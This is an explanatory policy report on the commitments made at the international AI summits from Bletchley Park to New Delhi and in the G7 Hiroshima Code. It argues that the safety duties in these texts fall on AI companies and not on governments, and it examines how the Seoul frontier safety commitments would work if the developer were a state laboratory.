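# International AI summit commitments addressed to companies rather than governments

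## The summits and the texts they produced

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence. The UK hosted the first at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK and South Korea ran the second, the AI Seoul Summit, in May 2024. France held the third in Paris in February 2025 with India as co-chair, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

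Each meeting produced at least one joint text. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had issued a code of conduct for AI developers two days before the first summit opened. None of these texts is legally binding, and most of the safety duties in them fall on the companies that build AI. Governments appear mainly as hosts, overseers, funders and researchers.

### The Hiroshima Code, October 2023

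Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and started the Hiroshima AI Process that year. On 30 October the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, together with the EU, released its main product, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima Code). The code, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes, lists eleven actions for developers, including testing models before release, guarding them against theft and reporting publicly on what they can do.

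In their statement, the G7 (2023) leaders called on "organizations developing advanced AI systems" to commit to the Code. They wrote it for these organizations rather than for states, so no state signed up to follow it. The *addressee* of a clause is the party it asks to act, which need not be the party that signed or issued the text. Seven governments and the EU issued the Code, and a company such as OpenAI is an addressee. The drafters added that public-sector bodies may also endorse the Code, so a state laboratory training large models could do so.

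The G7 process and the summit series are separate. The leaders' statement of 30 October mentions the Bletchley meeting only in its last line, as a UK event to look forward to, and the Hiroshima process has kept its own membership and calendar since. Japan convenes a Friends Group of supporting governments, which had 66 members when it met in Tokyo in March 2026, according to the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a scheme through which companies can report how they follow the Code, described in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The G7 process and the summits do overlap, for instance at Seoul, where the leaders promised to keep supporting the Code's use in practice.

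### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK government (2023) announced the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, the first day of the summit, with the endorsement of 28 countries and the EU. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the US and China, the two leading AI powers, alongside countries as varied as Brazil, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, describes Russia as a notable omission.

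The declaration concerns *frontier AI*, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model therefore stops qualifying once newer ones overtake it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was frontier AI when the delegates met at Bletchley, but it has long since been surpassed and no longer fits the definition. The declaration also covers some narrower systems with dangerous abilities, but the commitments companies made at Seoul six months later cover only general-purpose models.

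### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced several documents with different signatories. On 21 May the leaders of the EU and ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) agreed the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement of intent on safety research. The full texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Singh and colleagues give the number of countries as nine, but their own table names all ten. China, India and Brazil, which had all been at Bletchley, were not among the ten.

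The next day, a larger group of ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement. India rejoined for this statement. Compared with the Bletchley list, the group had lost Brazil, China and Ireland and gained Mexico and New Zealand.

Companies signed the third text. On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, called the Seoul commitments from here on. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names them:

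- from the US, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- from Canada, Cohere
- from France, Mistral AI
- from South Korea, Naver and Samsung Electronics
- from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- from China, Zhipu.ai

A Chinese developer made safety commitments at the summit, although the Chinese government signed nothing there. Among other things, the developers agreed to publish, before the Paris summit, a document on how they handle severe risks. On 7 February 2025, three days before that summit opened, the UK government updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to add further organisations. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts 20 organisations, including four that joined after the first announcement.

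The Seoul commitments, unlike any of the government texts on safety, address the same parties that signed them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, accordingly classes them as applying primarily to the private sector "rather than the government".

### Paris, February 2025

The French hosts renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its agenda to include jobs, energy and access to AI. Its main text is the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, dated 11 February 2025.

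Published counts of the signatories differ. Climate Action, an organisation that reported on the summit, counts 63 signatories: 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61 "countries and regional blocs", and Singh and colleagues give 57 states in one passage and 58 in another. Late endorsements would explain the differences, as they do for New Delhi, though none of these sources gives that explanation. This report uses the Climate Action figure below, which is the highest and the only one that separates countries from regional bodies.

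The US and the UK both declined to sign the declaration from the February 2025 Paris summit, for quite different reasons. The UK had founded the summit series only fifteen months earlier.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit centred on spreading the use of AI, especially in poorer countries. Participants gathered on 19 February 2026, but the New Delhi Declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day after most people expected it (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, *Fortune*).

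Reports of the number of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration range from 86 to 92, and nearly all were correct at some point, because the list kept growing. On 21 February India's IT minister spoke of 86 countries and two international organisations, 88 in all, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), posted by India's embassy in Belgrade, lists 89, with Bangladesh added. By 24 February Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) adds Colombia, for a total of 92 made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues write of 92 countries *plus* the EU and the fund, which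 counts the two organisations twice.

The 90 signatories include the US, the UK, China and Russia. The US, the UK and China had not all signed the same text in this summit series since Bletchley. Nigeria and Türkiye, which signed at Bletchley, are not among the 90.

Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, also signed the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to improve how they test those systems in underrepresented languages and cultures. Neither promise addresses the severe risks that were the focus of the Seoul commitments.

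Around the summit, India also announced a target of 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI calculation, for its national computing capacity by the end of 2026, Singh and colleagues report. The New Delhi Declaration contains neither this target nor any other figure for a government's compute. *Compute* can mean the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, as in the Indian target, or the number of operations they perform. The unit for operations is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.3. Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a machine by its FLOP per second. A machine that performs 10^18 FLOP per second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) performs 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

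| Text | Date | Issued or signed by | Notable absences | Where safety duties mainly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code | 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders, including the EU | States outside the G7 | Organisations developing advanced AI |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand from October 2024 | Russia | Developers of frontier AI |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China, India, Brazil | Developers and deployers of frontier AI |
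| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 developers, later 20 | | The developers that signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil, Ireland | Developers, with governments as overseers |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | US, UK | No new duties for developers; the signatories noted earlier voluntary commitments |
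| New Delhi Declaration | 19–21 February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Nigeria, Türkiye | Industry, through voluntary measures |
| New Delhi company commitments | February 2026 | 13 developers | | The developers that signed, on usage data and languages |

### What "non-binding" means

A non-binding text creates political expectations, but no court can enforce it against a government or a company. A government that ignores it may face awkward questions at the next summit.

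The Bletchley text ends with a list of "countries represented" and the New Delhi text with a list of "endorsing" countries. Reports often say that countries "signed" the summit texts, which suggests more ceremony than there was. The Seoul Declaration has no provision for ratification, the step by which a state accepts a treaty as law, although Singh and colleagues write that governments "ratified" it.

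The drafters made clear that these texts were voluntary. The G7 offered the Hiroshima Code as "voluntary guidance", and the Seoul developers described their promises as "voluntary commitments". At Bletchley the governments chose verbs like "affirm" and "encourage", and resolved to act on frontier risks only "as appropriate". In New Delhi they described nearly every initiative they took note of as "voluntary". For the Paris statement, the clearest evidence is an EU procedural notice, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), which classifies the statement as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. The notice also shows how light the process was, with the written vote among the member states opening on 5 February 2025 and ending by the evening of the 6th, after two extensions.

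Several people who welcomed the companies' commitments saw them as a first step towards law. In the UK government's release on the Seoul commitments, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. After the New Delhi summit, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that he hoped for a process leading to binding international agreements.

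### Who signed and who has to act

Governments signed the Bletchley and Paris texts, both Seoul government texts and the New Delhi Declaration. Calling the summit commitments "addressed to companies" therefore describes who bears the safety duties. In the clearest case, Bletchley, every signatory was a state or the EU, but the sentence about who must keep frontier AI safe singles out the "actors developing frontier AI capabilities".

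The governments themselves promised to cooperate, support research, build up public expertise, set rules for companies and meet again. Those promises concern AI that somebody else makes. An *own-conduct commitment* is a promise by a state about AI that it builds, buys, runs or trains itself. An example would be a UK promise to put any large model trained by its Ministry of Defence through outside safety tests before using it, as opposed to a promise to test OpenAI's models.

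No government made a promise of that kind in the texts from the Hiroshima Code to the New Delhi Declaration, or accepted a limit on the compute it owns or a duty to report it. Legal risk cannot explain much of this, since a state's promise about its own models would have been just as unenforceable as those 16 developers made in Seoul.

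## What each text asks of companies and what it asks of governments

No government promised anything about its own AI in any of six texts: the Hiroshima Code, the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration. Readers can check this by finding the sentences in which governments commit to do something and seeing what they commit to. These sentences are fairly easy to find because they usually contain "we resolve", "we plan", "we intend" or "we are committed".

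### Five kinds of promise

A government in these texts can promise:

- to cooperate, by meeting, talking or lining up its work with that of other governments
- to study AI, by researching its risks or testing models
- to regulate it, which here includes soft measures such as monitoring how companies follow a voluntary code
- to fund or share things, such as data, training or access to computers
- to act in a certain way with its own AI, which is own conduct

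Some sentences are easy to classify. At Bletchley, governments resolved to "support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", which is a promise to study. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers were "committed" to making AI resources easier to get for small firms, universities and individuals, which falls under funding or sharing.

A harder case in the same statement is the ministers' recognition of their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", meaning tests by someone other than the developer, for frontier models developed in their jurisdictions. This looks like a promise to regulate, since the government's part is to get somebody else's model tested, but the wording also covers models that governments develop themselves. If Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, trained a frontier model, the role would cover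 that model too. Even so, the US government could urge outside tests of OpenAI's and Google's models and refuse them at Los Alamos without breaching the statement.

That suggests a test for doubtful cases. If a government could keep a promise without changing anything about its own AI, the promise is not an own-conduct commitment.

The table includes sentences that only recognise a role, although these are not strictly promises. Reading the texts this generously is the most likely way to find commitments about a party's own conduct.

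| Text | Cooperate | Study | Regulate | Fund or share | Own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Work together; keep up a global dialogue | Identify shared risks; support a research network | Build national policies based on risk | None | None |
| Hiroshima Code | None | None | Propose tools for monitoring organisations | None | None |
| Seoul Declaration and annex | Strengthen work through the UN, G7 and other bodies | Build a network for safety science | Support use of the Hiroshima Code | Share best practices | None |
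| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Promote inclusive AI together | Look for thresholds of severe risk | Set frameworks; promote outside evaluation | Widen access to AI resources; promote AI education | None |
| Paris statement | Start a UN dialogue on AI governance | Follow AI's effects on energy and jobs | Continue work on transparency | Back public-interest AI projects | None |
| New Delhi Declaration | Foster shared understanding | None | None | None | None |

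### The Bletchley Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration places its heaviest duty on "actors developing frontier AI capabilities". They have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing, evaluations and other measures. "Actors" is a broader term than "companies". Shortly before this, the declaration lists the actors with a role in AI safety, starting with nations, so a state that trained its own frontier model would seem to carry the strong responsibility too.

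This is the best argument for reading the declaration as covering governments, but it is only partly right, because the governments were affirming a general principle about developers. None of them said it was a developer itself or committed to testing anything it had built. A few lines later, when setting out their own agenda, they narrowed the wording and called for "increased transparency by private actors developing frontier AI capabilities". A public laboratory with a frontier model would be covered only by a weaker request, in which the governments encourage "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities in a "context-appropriate" way.

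The governments made six promises of their own at Bletchley. They resolved to work together on safe AI, to step up their cooperation on frontier risks, to support the research network, and to sustain a global dialogue and continue safety research. In their agenda, they also promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in response.

The only phrase that might apply to a government's own AI is in the policy item, where the governments list "developing relevant public sector capability and scientific research" alongside transparency by private actors, metrics and testing tools. Read alone, "public sector capability" could mean that governments will build AI systems, or that they will hire people who understand such systems well enough to check them.

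The documents around the declaration favour government checks on companies. The day after it came out, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met the heads of the main AI companies. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, governments planned to invest in public sector capability "for testing and other safety research". The UK had just launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, and the statement gives building this capability as the institute's purpose. A week later the technology minister Paul Scully told parliament that the investment would let governments steward industry and "directly scrutinise from a technical standpoint" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

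This evidence comes from the host and its closest partners. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) describes the leaders' group as a smaller one that agreed an additional statement. Eighteen of the Bletchley countries, including China and India, had no part in it, and nothing obliges them to read "public sector capability" as the UK does. An official in Beijing could take it to mean state-built models.

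It would not matter much if he did, because a government could keep a promise to acquire AI by training a huge model and testing nothing. On either reading, the phrase does not commit a government to handling its own AI safely.

The UK government's press release on the leaders' session described the testing plan as "a move away from responsibility for determining the safety" of frontier models lying with companies alone. That is a fair description, and testing other people's models is expensive and difficult. But governments that agree to test companies' models have not made any commitment about their own development or use of AI.

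Some participants wanted to go further, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists eight more ambitious subjects for later summits, such as putting the voluntary commitments into law or presuming a model dangerous until it is shown to be safe. Several would have governments make rules for developers or test their models, but the list doesn't mention models that governments build. The closest item, which participants only discussed, is a suggestion that any AI used in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. That would apply to AI in a state-owned power grid.

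### The Hiroshima Code

Of the six texts, the Hiroshima Code goes into the most detail on what developers should do, and it contains the fewest promises by governments. It calls on organisations to take eleven actions:

1. Find and reduce risks throughout a model's life, using both internal and independent outside tests.
2. Watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish reports on what each significant new system can do, where it falls short and how people should and should not use it.
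4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
6. Protect models against theft, hacking and disloyal staff.
7. Help people recognise AI-generated content, for instance through watermarks, where this is technically feasible.
8. Give priority to research on safety and to reducing risks.
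9. Give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change, disease and poor education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and use them where appropriate.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The tests in the first action should cover, among other things, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Organisations should also avoid building or releasing systems that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, which the G7 called "not acceptable". Participants at Bletchley expected the Code to become a baseline for leading AI developers, according to the chair's summary.

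The governments gave themselves a different task and a looser timetable. Organisations are to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The governments expressly commit only to developing proposals for monitoring tools that "help organizations stay accountable", a commitment that led to the OECD's reporting questionnaire. This is a promise of soft regulation, and the monitoring covers organisations but not the governments themselves.

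#### Public bodies may endorse the Code

Near the top, the version of the Code published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that "entities from academia, civil society, the private sector, and/or the public sector" may endorse it. Including the public sector shows that the Code was written with public bodies in mind as developers, or at least was not meant to exclude them.

If a health ministry trained a large medical model and then endorsed the Code, the Code would ask it to let outsiders test the model, publish the results and protect the model's weights, the numbers set in training that a thief would need to copy the model. The endorsement would be fully an own-conduct commitment, because the ministry could follow the Code only by applying these measures to its own model.

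The G7 Code sets out safety duties that a state developer could adopt as written. The seven governments could have added a line endorsing the Code for their own ministries and laboratories, but they did not. The Code states only that the organisations that "may endorse" it "may include" public ones, which allows public bodies to endorse it but commits none of them to do so.

Companies have also endorsed the Code only loosely. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), they have not signed on to it in the way they signed certain national commitments. The questionnaire in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* also seems to have been written for firms. Its optional question about size offers four kinds of "enterprise", from micro to large, so a ministry filling it in would have to skip the question or call itself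 an enterprise.

#### "States must abide"

The Code's only "must" applies to governments, and unusually, the wording is stronger for them than for companies: "States must abide by their obligations under international human rights law". In the same sentence, private sector activities "should" be in line with voluntary frameworks such as the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights.

The human rights obligations in the Code are the strongest candidate in the six texts for a commitment about governments' own conduct. A government that used a language model to pick out peaceful critics for arrest would be breaking them, and it could not comply without changing how it used the model. The Los Alamos example failed that test. These obligations are also legally binding, unlike everything else in the Code.

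The sentence still does not count as an own-conduct commitment, because the governments promised nothing new. States that have joined human rights treaties already have these duties, whatever tools they use. The sentence also leaves out most of what the eleven actions cover. A government could comply fully with human rights law and still leave a dangerous model poorly secured or keep its test results secret. A commitment by G7 governments to publish a human rights assessment of each advanced AI system they use would have counted, but the Code contains nothing like it.

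### The two Seoul texts

In one sentence of the Seoul Declaration, the leaders recognise "the particular responsibility of organizations developing and deploying frontier AI" and, "in this regard", note the companies' Seoul commitments. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* calls the companies' agreement the key outcome of the Seoul summit, which seems right.

"Organizations", like "actors" at Bletchley, can include public bodies. "Deploying" brings in more of them, because far more governments use frontier AI than build it. For example, a tax office that answers questions with a chatbot built on GPT-4 is deploying frontier AI. As at Bletchley, though, the leaders were stating where responsibility lies, and no government said what it would do about its own use of frontier AI.

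Most of the leaders' own promises are about science. They support creating AI safety institutes and want the institutes to work together. The annex lists steps that this work "may include", one of which is sharing information about models, "including their capabilities, limitations, and risks as appropriate". Such sharing would be state conduct if, for example, the US told France what its own laboratories' models could do. But "may" and "as appropriate" leave the choice to each government, and the annex introduces the institutes as working on commercially and publicly available systems.

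The ministers who met the next day were more specific about regulation. In the text on the Australian government website, they recognise three roles:

- establishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models
- promoting outside evaluation of models that could pose severe risks
- helping to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards

The governments planned to work on the thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This was the closest they came to setting themselves a deadline for safety work, and that work was still to set limits for developers. The ministers also reaffirmed "the particular responsibility of developers for the safety of these systems".

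Two other passages in the ministers' statement come closer to addressing states' own conduct. In one, the ministers warn that AI could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and affirm "the continuing importance of acting consistently with relevant international law". They name the conventions that ban both kinds of weapon, a UN Security Council resolution on keeping such weapons from non-state groups, and human rights law, and they add "in accordance with each state's obligations". This law does limit what governments may do with AI, since a state that used AI to design a nerve agent for its army would violate the chemical weapons ban. But that ban is decades older than the summit and has no exception for weapons designed with software, and the ministers added nothing to it, just as the G7 added nothing to human rights law.

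The other, more revealing passage is about public services. The ministers recognise the "transformative benefits of AI for the public sector" in administration, welfare, education and healthcare, including "automated procedures that enhance citizen experience". Here the state is a buyer and user of AI, in offices that decide who receives benefits and who waits for treatment. The ministers could have promised that a welfare ministry would test such a system before relying on it, or tell people when it had played a part in a decision. They put the passage under "Innovation" and attached no such condition. Another part of the statement encourages accountability among "all relevant actors", without a specific promise from the governments themselves.

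### The Paris statement

The Paris statement makes no new requests of developers, and its signatories only "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. Diplomats have long argued over how much approval that verb conveys. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001), a draft decision, settles the question for UN documents by stating that the terms "constitute neither approval nor disapproval". The summits are outside the UN and can use the terms differently, but the foreign ministries involved know the convention well.

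When the signatories acted, they mostly launched or welcomed initiatives. The largest is a Public Interest AI platform, which a group of founding members set up. According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), it will support projects in "data, model development, openness and transparency, audit, compute, talent, financing and collaboration". Some of these projects may use public money to produce models, which brings governments close to building AI, but the commitment is still only to fund or share. The statement sets no safety terms for the models, and a government could fund them without taking on any duty towards them.

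Two of the other initiatives are promises to study AI's effects. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and saw a need for a network of observatories on jobs. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, both of which UN members had already agreed to in 2024. Their most direct promise on risk is to continue addressing AI's threat to "information integrity", the reliability of what people read and hear, and working on transparency. They did not say whose AI should become more transparent, so a government could keep this promise by working only on the transparency of companies' AI.

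The mention of humanitarian law is the weakest of the near exceptions. This law protects civilians and prisoners in armed conflict, and it applies mainly to soldiers and their commanders, so a commitment to respect it when using AI would be a commitment about the state's own forces. The signatories make no such commitment. They only "underline the need for a global reflection" that covers humanitarian law alongside subjects such as consumer protection and linguistic diversity. A note attached to the statement, which appears in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), also restricts the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", which excludes military use.

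### The New Delhi Declaration

By the New Delhi summit, governments had almost stopped making commitments. In six sentences of the final text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, they "take note" of initiatives, including a charter on access to AI, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on training workers. If the phrase means what it does at the UN, the endorsing states did not even approve of these initiatives. They did say that they would "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, and that they looked forward to further cooperation.

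The declaration has a short section on safety, headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, the governments recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". At Bletchley they had planned to build their own policies in response to frontier risks, but here they only recognise that such policies matter. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the declaration had no concrete commitments to regulate AI and that critics found it too generic to protect the public.

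IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, a page from the host government's AI programme, lists twelve documents, including a charter, a guidance note and two sets of guiding principles. Only the text the companies signed has the word "commitments" in its title.

The governments seem to speak as developers in one sentence, where they recognise that a set of voluntary principles on efficient AI "would guide us towards development of resilient and efficient AI systems". "Us" can only mean the endorsing countries and organisations, some of which develop AI. The wording "will guide the systems we develop" would have been a commitment about their own conduct, though on electricity and reliability rather than catastrophic risk. But "development" can equally mean the progress of AI in a country as a whole, and the governments only recognised that voluntary principles "would" guide them. A government that endorsed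 the declaration could therefore train a wasteful, fragile model without going back on anything it had said.

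## How the Seoul commitments work, and what changes when the developer is a state

The commitments that developers signed at Seoul are much more practical than the governments' texts. A developer can follow the eight paragraphs, numbered I to VIII, as a procedure from before training until after release. Most of the results go into a *safety framework*, a published document on how the developer assesses severe risks, where it sets limits and what it does when a model reaches them.

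### The eight paragraphs

In the full text, which AGORA reproduces, the developers promise to:

1. Assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before release.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
3. Explain how they will find and apply safeguards, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased weights from theft.
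4. Set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. They will continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it, and "in the extreme" they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in their ability to do all of this.
6. Stick to the first five promises, and give people clear responsibility and enough resources for carrying them out.
7. Tell the public how they are doing this, with two exceptions, and share more detail with trusted outsiders.
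8. Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the models, the framework and the developer's adherence to it.

A *threshold* is the level of risk or capability at which a developer says a model would be intolerable without further safeguards. Developers have a lot of freedom in defining one, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets one such threshold in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

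Suppose a company adopts this threshold and finds in its tests that a new model crosses it. Under paragraph III, it might add filters that block requests about such weapons and tighten its security against theft. It would then test the model again by having skilled people try to get around the filters. If the company concludes that the remaining risk is low enough, paragraph IV allows it to release the model. If no safeguard works, it has promised to stop, even though it has already paid for the training.

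### Where developers keep discretion

The promise to stop is the strictest of the commitments, and the developers did not qualify it with "as appropriate". They used that phrase four times elsewhere: for assessing risks before and during training, considering evaluation results, taking their government's advice on thresholds, and sharing details they cannot publish.

Even so, the promise to stop depends on the developer's own judgement, because the developer both sets the threshold and decides whether the model stays below it once the safeguards are in place. A company that sets its thresholds very high may never have to stop, and the commitments give nobody the power to overrule it.

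Paragraph VII has two exceptions to publication, one for information that would increase risk and one for sensitive commercial information. The first is sensible, since a detailed account of how a filter works could help people evade it. The second applies only if the commercial harm would be out of proportion to the benefit to society, but the developer makes that judgment about its own secrets. Paragraph VIII is looser still, because the words "if at all" allow a developer that involves no outsiders to comply by saying so.

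Developers may also change their approach, as long as they tell the public and give reasons. Anthropic made a large change in 2026. It had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. Publishing that reason satisfies the Seoul rule on changes. It is less clear that the new policy fits paragraph IV, in which developers promised to stop without any condition about competitors.

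### What the home government does

The commitments define a developer's *home government* as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI this is the US, and for Mistral it is France. Governments have a role in four of the eight paragraphs:

- In paragraph I, the home government is an evaluator whose results the developer should consider, and it can also name other suitable evaluators.
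- In paragraph II, it is a source of advice on thresholds. The thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that it has joined.
- In paragraph VII, it receives information that the developer cannot publish, either directly or through a body it appoints.
- In paragraph VIII, governments in general are among the outsiders whose involvement the developer should explain.

These roles impose no duties on home governments. France, for example, does not have to test Mistral's models, comment on its thresholds or act on a worrying report. A home government also need not have agreed to its role. China signed nothing at Seoul, but as Zhipu's home government it became a possible adviser on the company's thresholds and a recipient of its confidential safety information.

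The arrangement makes sense for a private company. A company has commercial reasons to play down a risk, while its government has weaker ones, knows more about weapons and can keep secrets. Someone outside the company can still see safety information that the public cannot. But this only helps if the developer and the government are separate bodies with different interests.

### A government laboratory under the same rules

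Suppose the UK's technology department sets up a national laboratory to train a frontier model for the civil service and the armed forces. The laboratory signs the Seoul commitments as they stand and adopts the weapons threshold described above. The government's testing body, now named the AI Security Institute, is part of the same department, so one minister answers for both the laboratory and the institute.

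Much of the procedure still works. A model's ability to explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't depend on who owns it, so the laboratory can run the tests in paragraph I as well as a company could. It can also write down its thresholds, pay for safety research and make named officials responsible for each step. It may protect the model from theft better than a company would, since governments have long experience of keeping secrets on closed networks. The clause on international agreements becomes stronger, because the Chemical Weapons Convention directly binds the British state, which includes the laboratory.

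The first failure is in outside evaluation. If the AI Security Institute tests the model, the minister who wants the model finished is also in charge of the people who might advise against it. The laboratory could hire an independent evaluator such as METR instead, but the words "as appropriate" in the commitments allow it not to. If the model is secret, the evaluators will need security clearance, which the government can refuse.

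The advice on thresholds is circular for the same reason, and a military model adds a second problem. A company would usually treat skill at hacking as a risk, but a defence ministry may have ordered the model for that skill. The laboratory would then be setting a limit on an ability its customer wants, with that customer's government advising it.

On paper, the promise to stop is no weaker for the state laboratory than for a company, because both judge their own risks. But if a company judges badly, the government can pass a law or refuse to buy its products, whereas to respond to its own laboratory it would have to act against itself. States do this when parliament, courts or public auditors hold a ministry to account, but the Seoul text gives none of these bodies a role and treats the home government as a single actor.

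Paragraph VII fails almost completely when the developer is a state. A military laboratory could withhold nearly everything on the grounds that publishing it would increase risk. A company that did this should still share the details with trusted outsiders, including its home government. The laboratory's home government already has the details, so sharing them with it would inform nobody new. Under paragraph VIII, the laboratory could truthfully report that the government took part at every stage, although the government would not be an outsider.

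A government could fix most of this. It could move the testing institute to a different minister or create an independent regulator. The US Congress did something similar in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The laboratory could also share its confidential findings with a parliamentary committee or an allied government, since home governments are only one example of the "trusted actors" in paragraph VII. But the government would have to make these arrangements itself, whereas a private company already has a separate home government.

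### Signatories that belong to a state, or nearly do

One of the original 16 signatories, the Technology Innovation Institute, is a laboratory of the government of Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UK government called all 16 signatories "companies" when it announced the commitments, but the institute's *Who We Are* page describes it as part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council. The council also writes that the emirate's government established it and that it works through the institute.

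The institute makes the Falcon language models, and public money supports them. According to Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?*, the council's secretary general announced $300 million for open-source AI models, with the institute leading the work at first. The emirate is also a customer. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement announced that TAMM, the emirate's platform for public services, had adopted the Falcon models.

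The same council may also help write the rules. AD SME's *Advanced Technology Research Council*, a profile for small businesses, lists both pooling research funds and "driving policy and regulation" among the council's tasks. The quoted phrase could mean something much narrower than regulating AI safety, but it still gives one body responsibility for both research funding and some kind of rule-making.

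Strictly, the institute's home government is the UAE's, since the Seoul definition refers to the country, not the emirate. The institute therefore has an overseer above the emirate, though probably not a very independent one, because the ruler of Abu Dhabi is also the president of the UAE.

The institute's signature is the closest thing in the summit series to a government commitment about its own conduct. Part of a government promised to test its own models and, in extreme cases, not to develop them, and it cannot keep that promise without changing how it handles its own AI. But the institute signed only for itself, and neither Abu Dhabi nor the UAE promised anything about models that other public bodies build or use.

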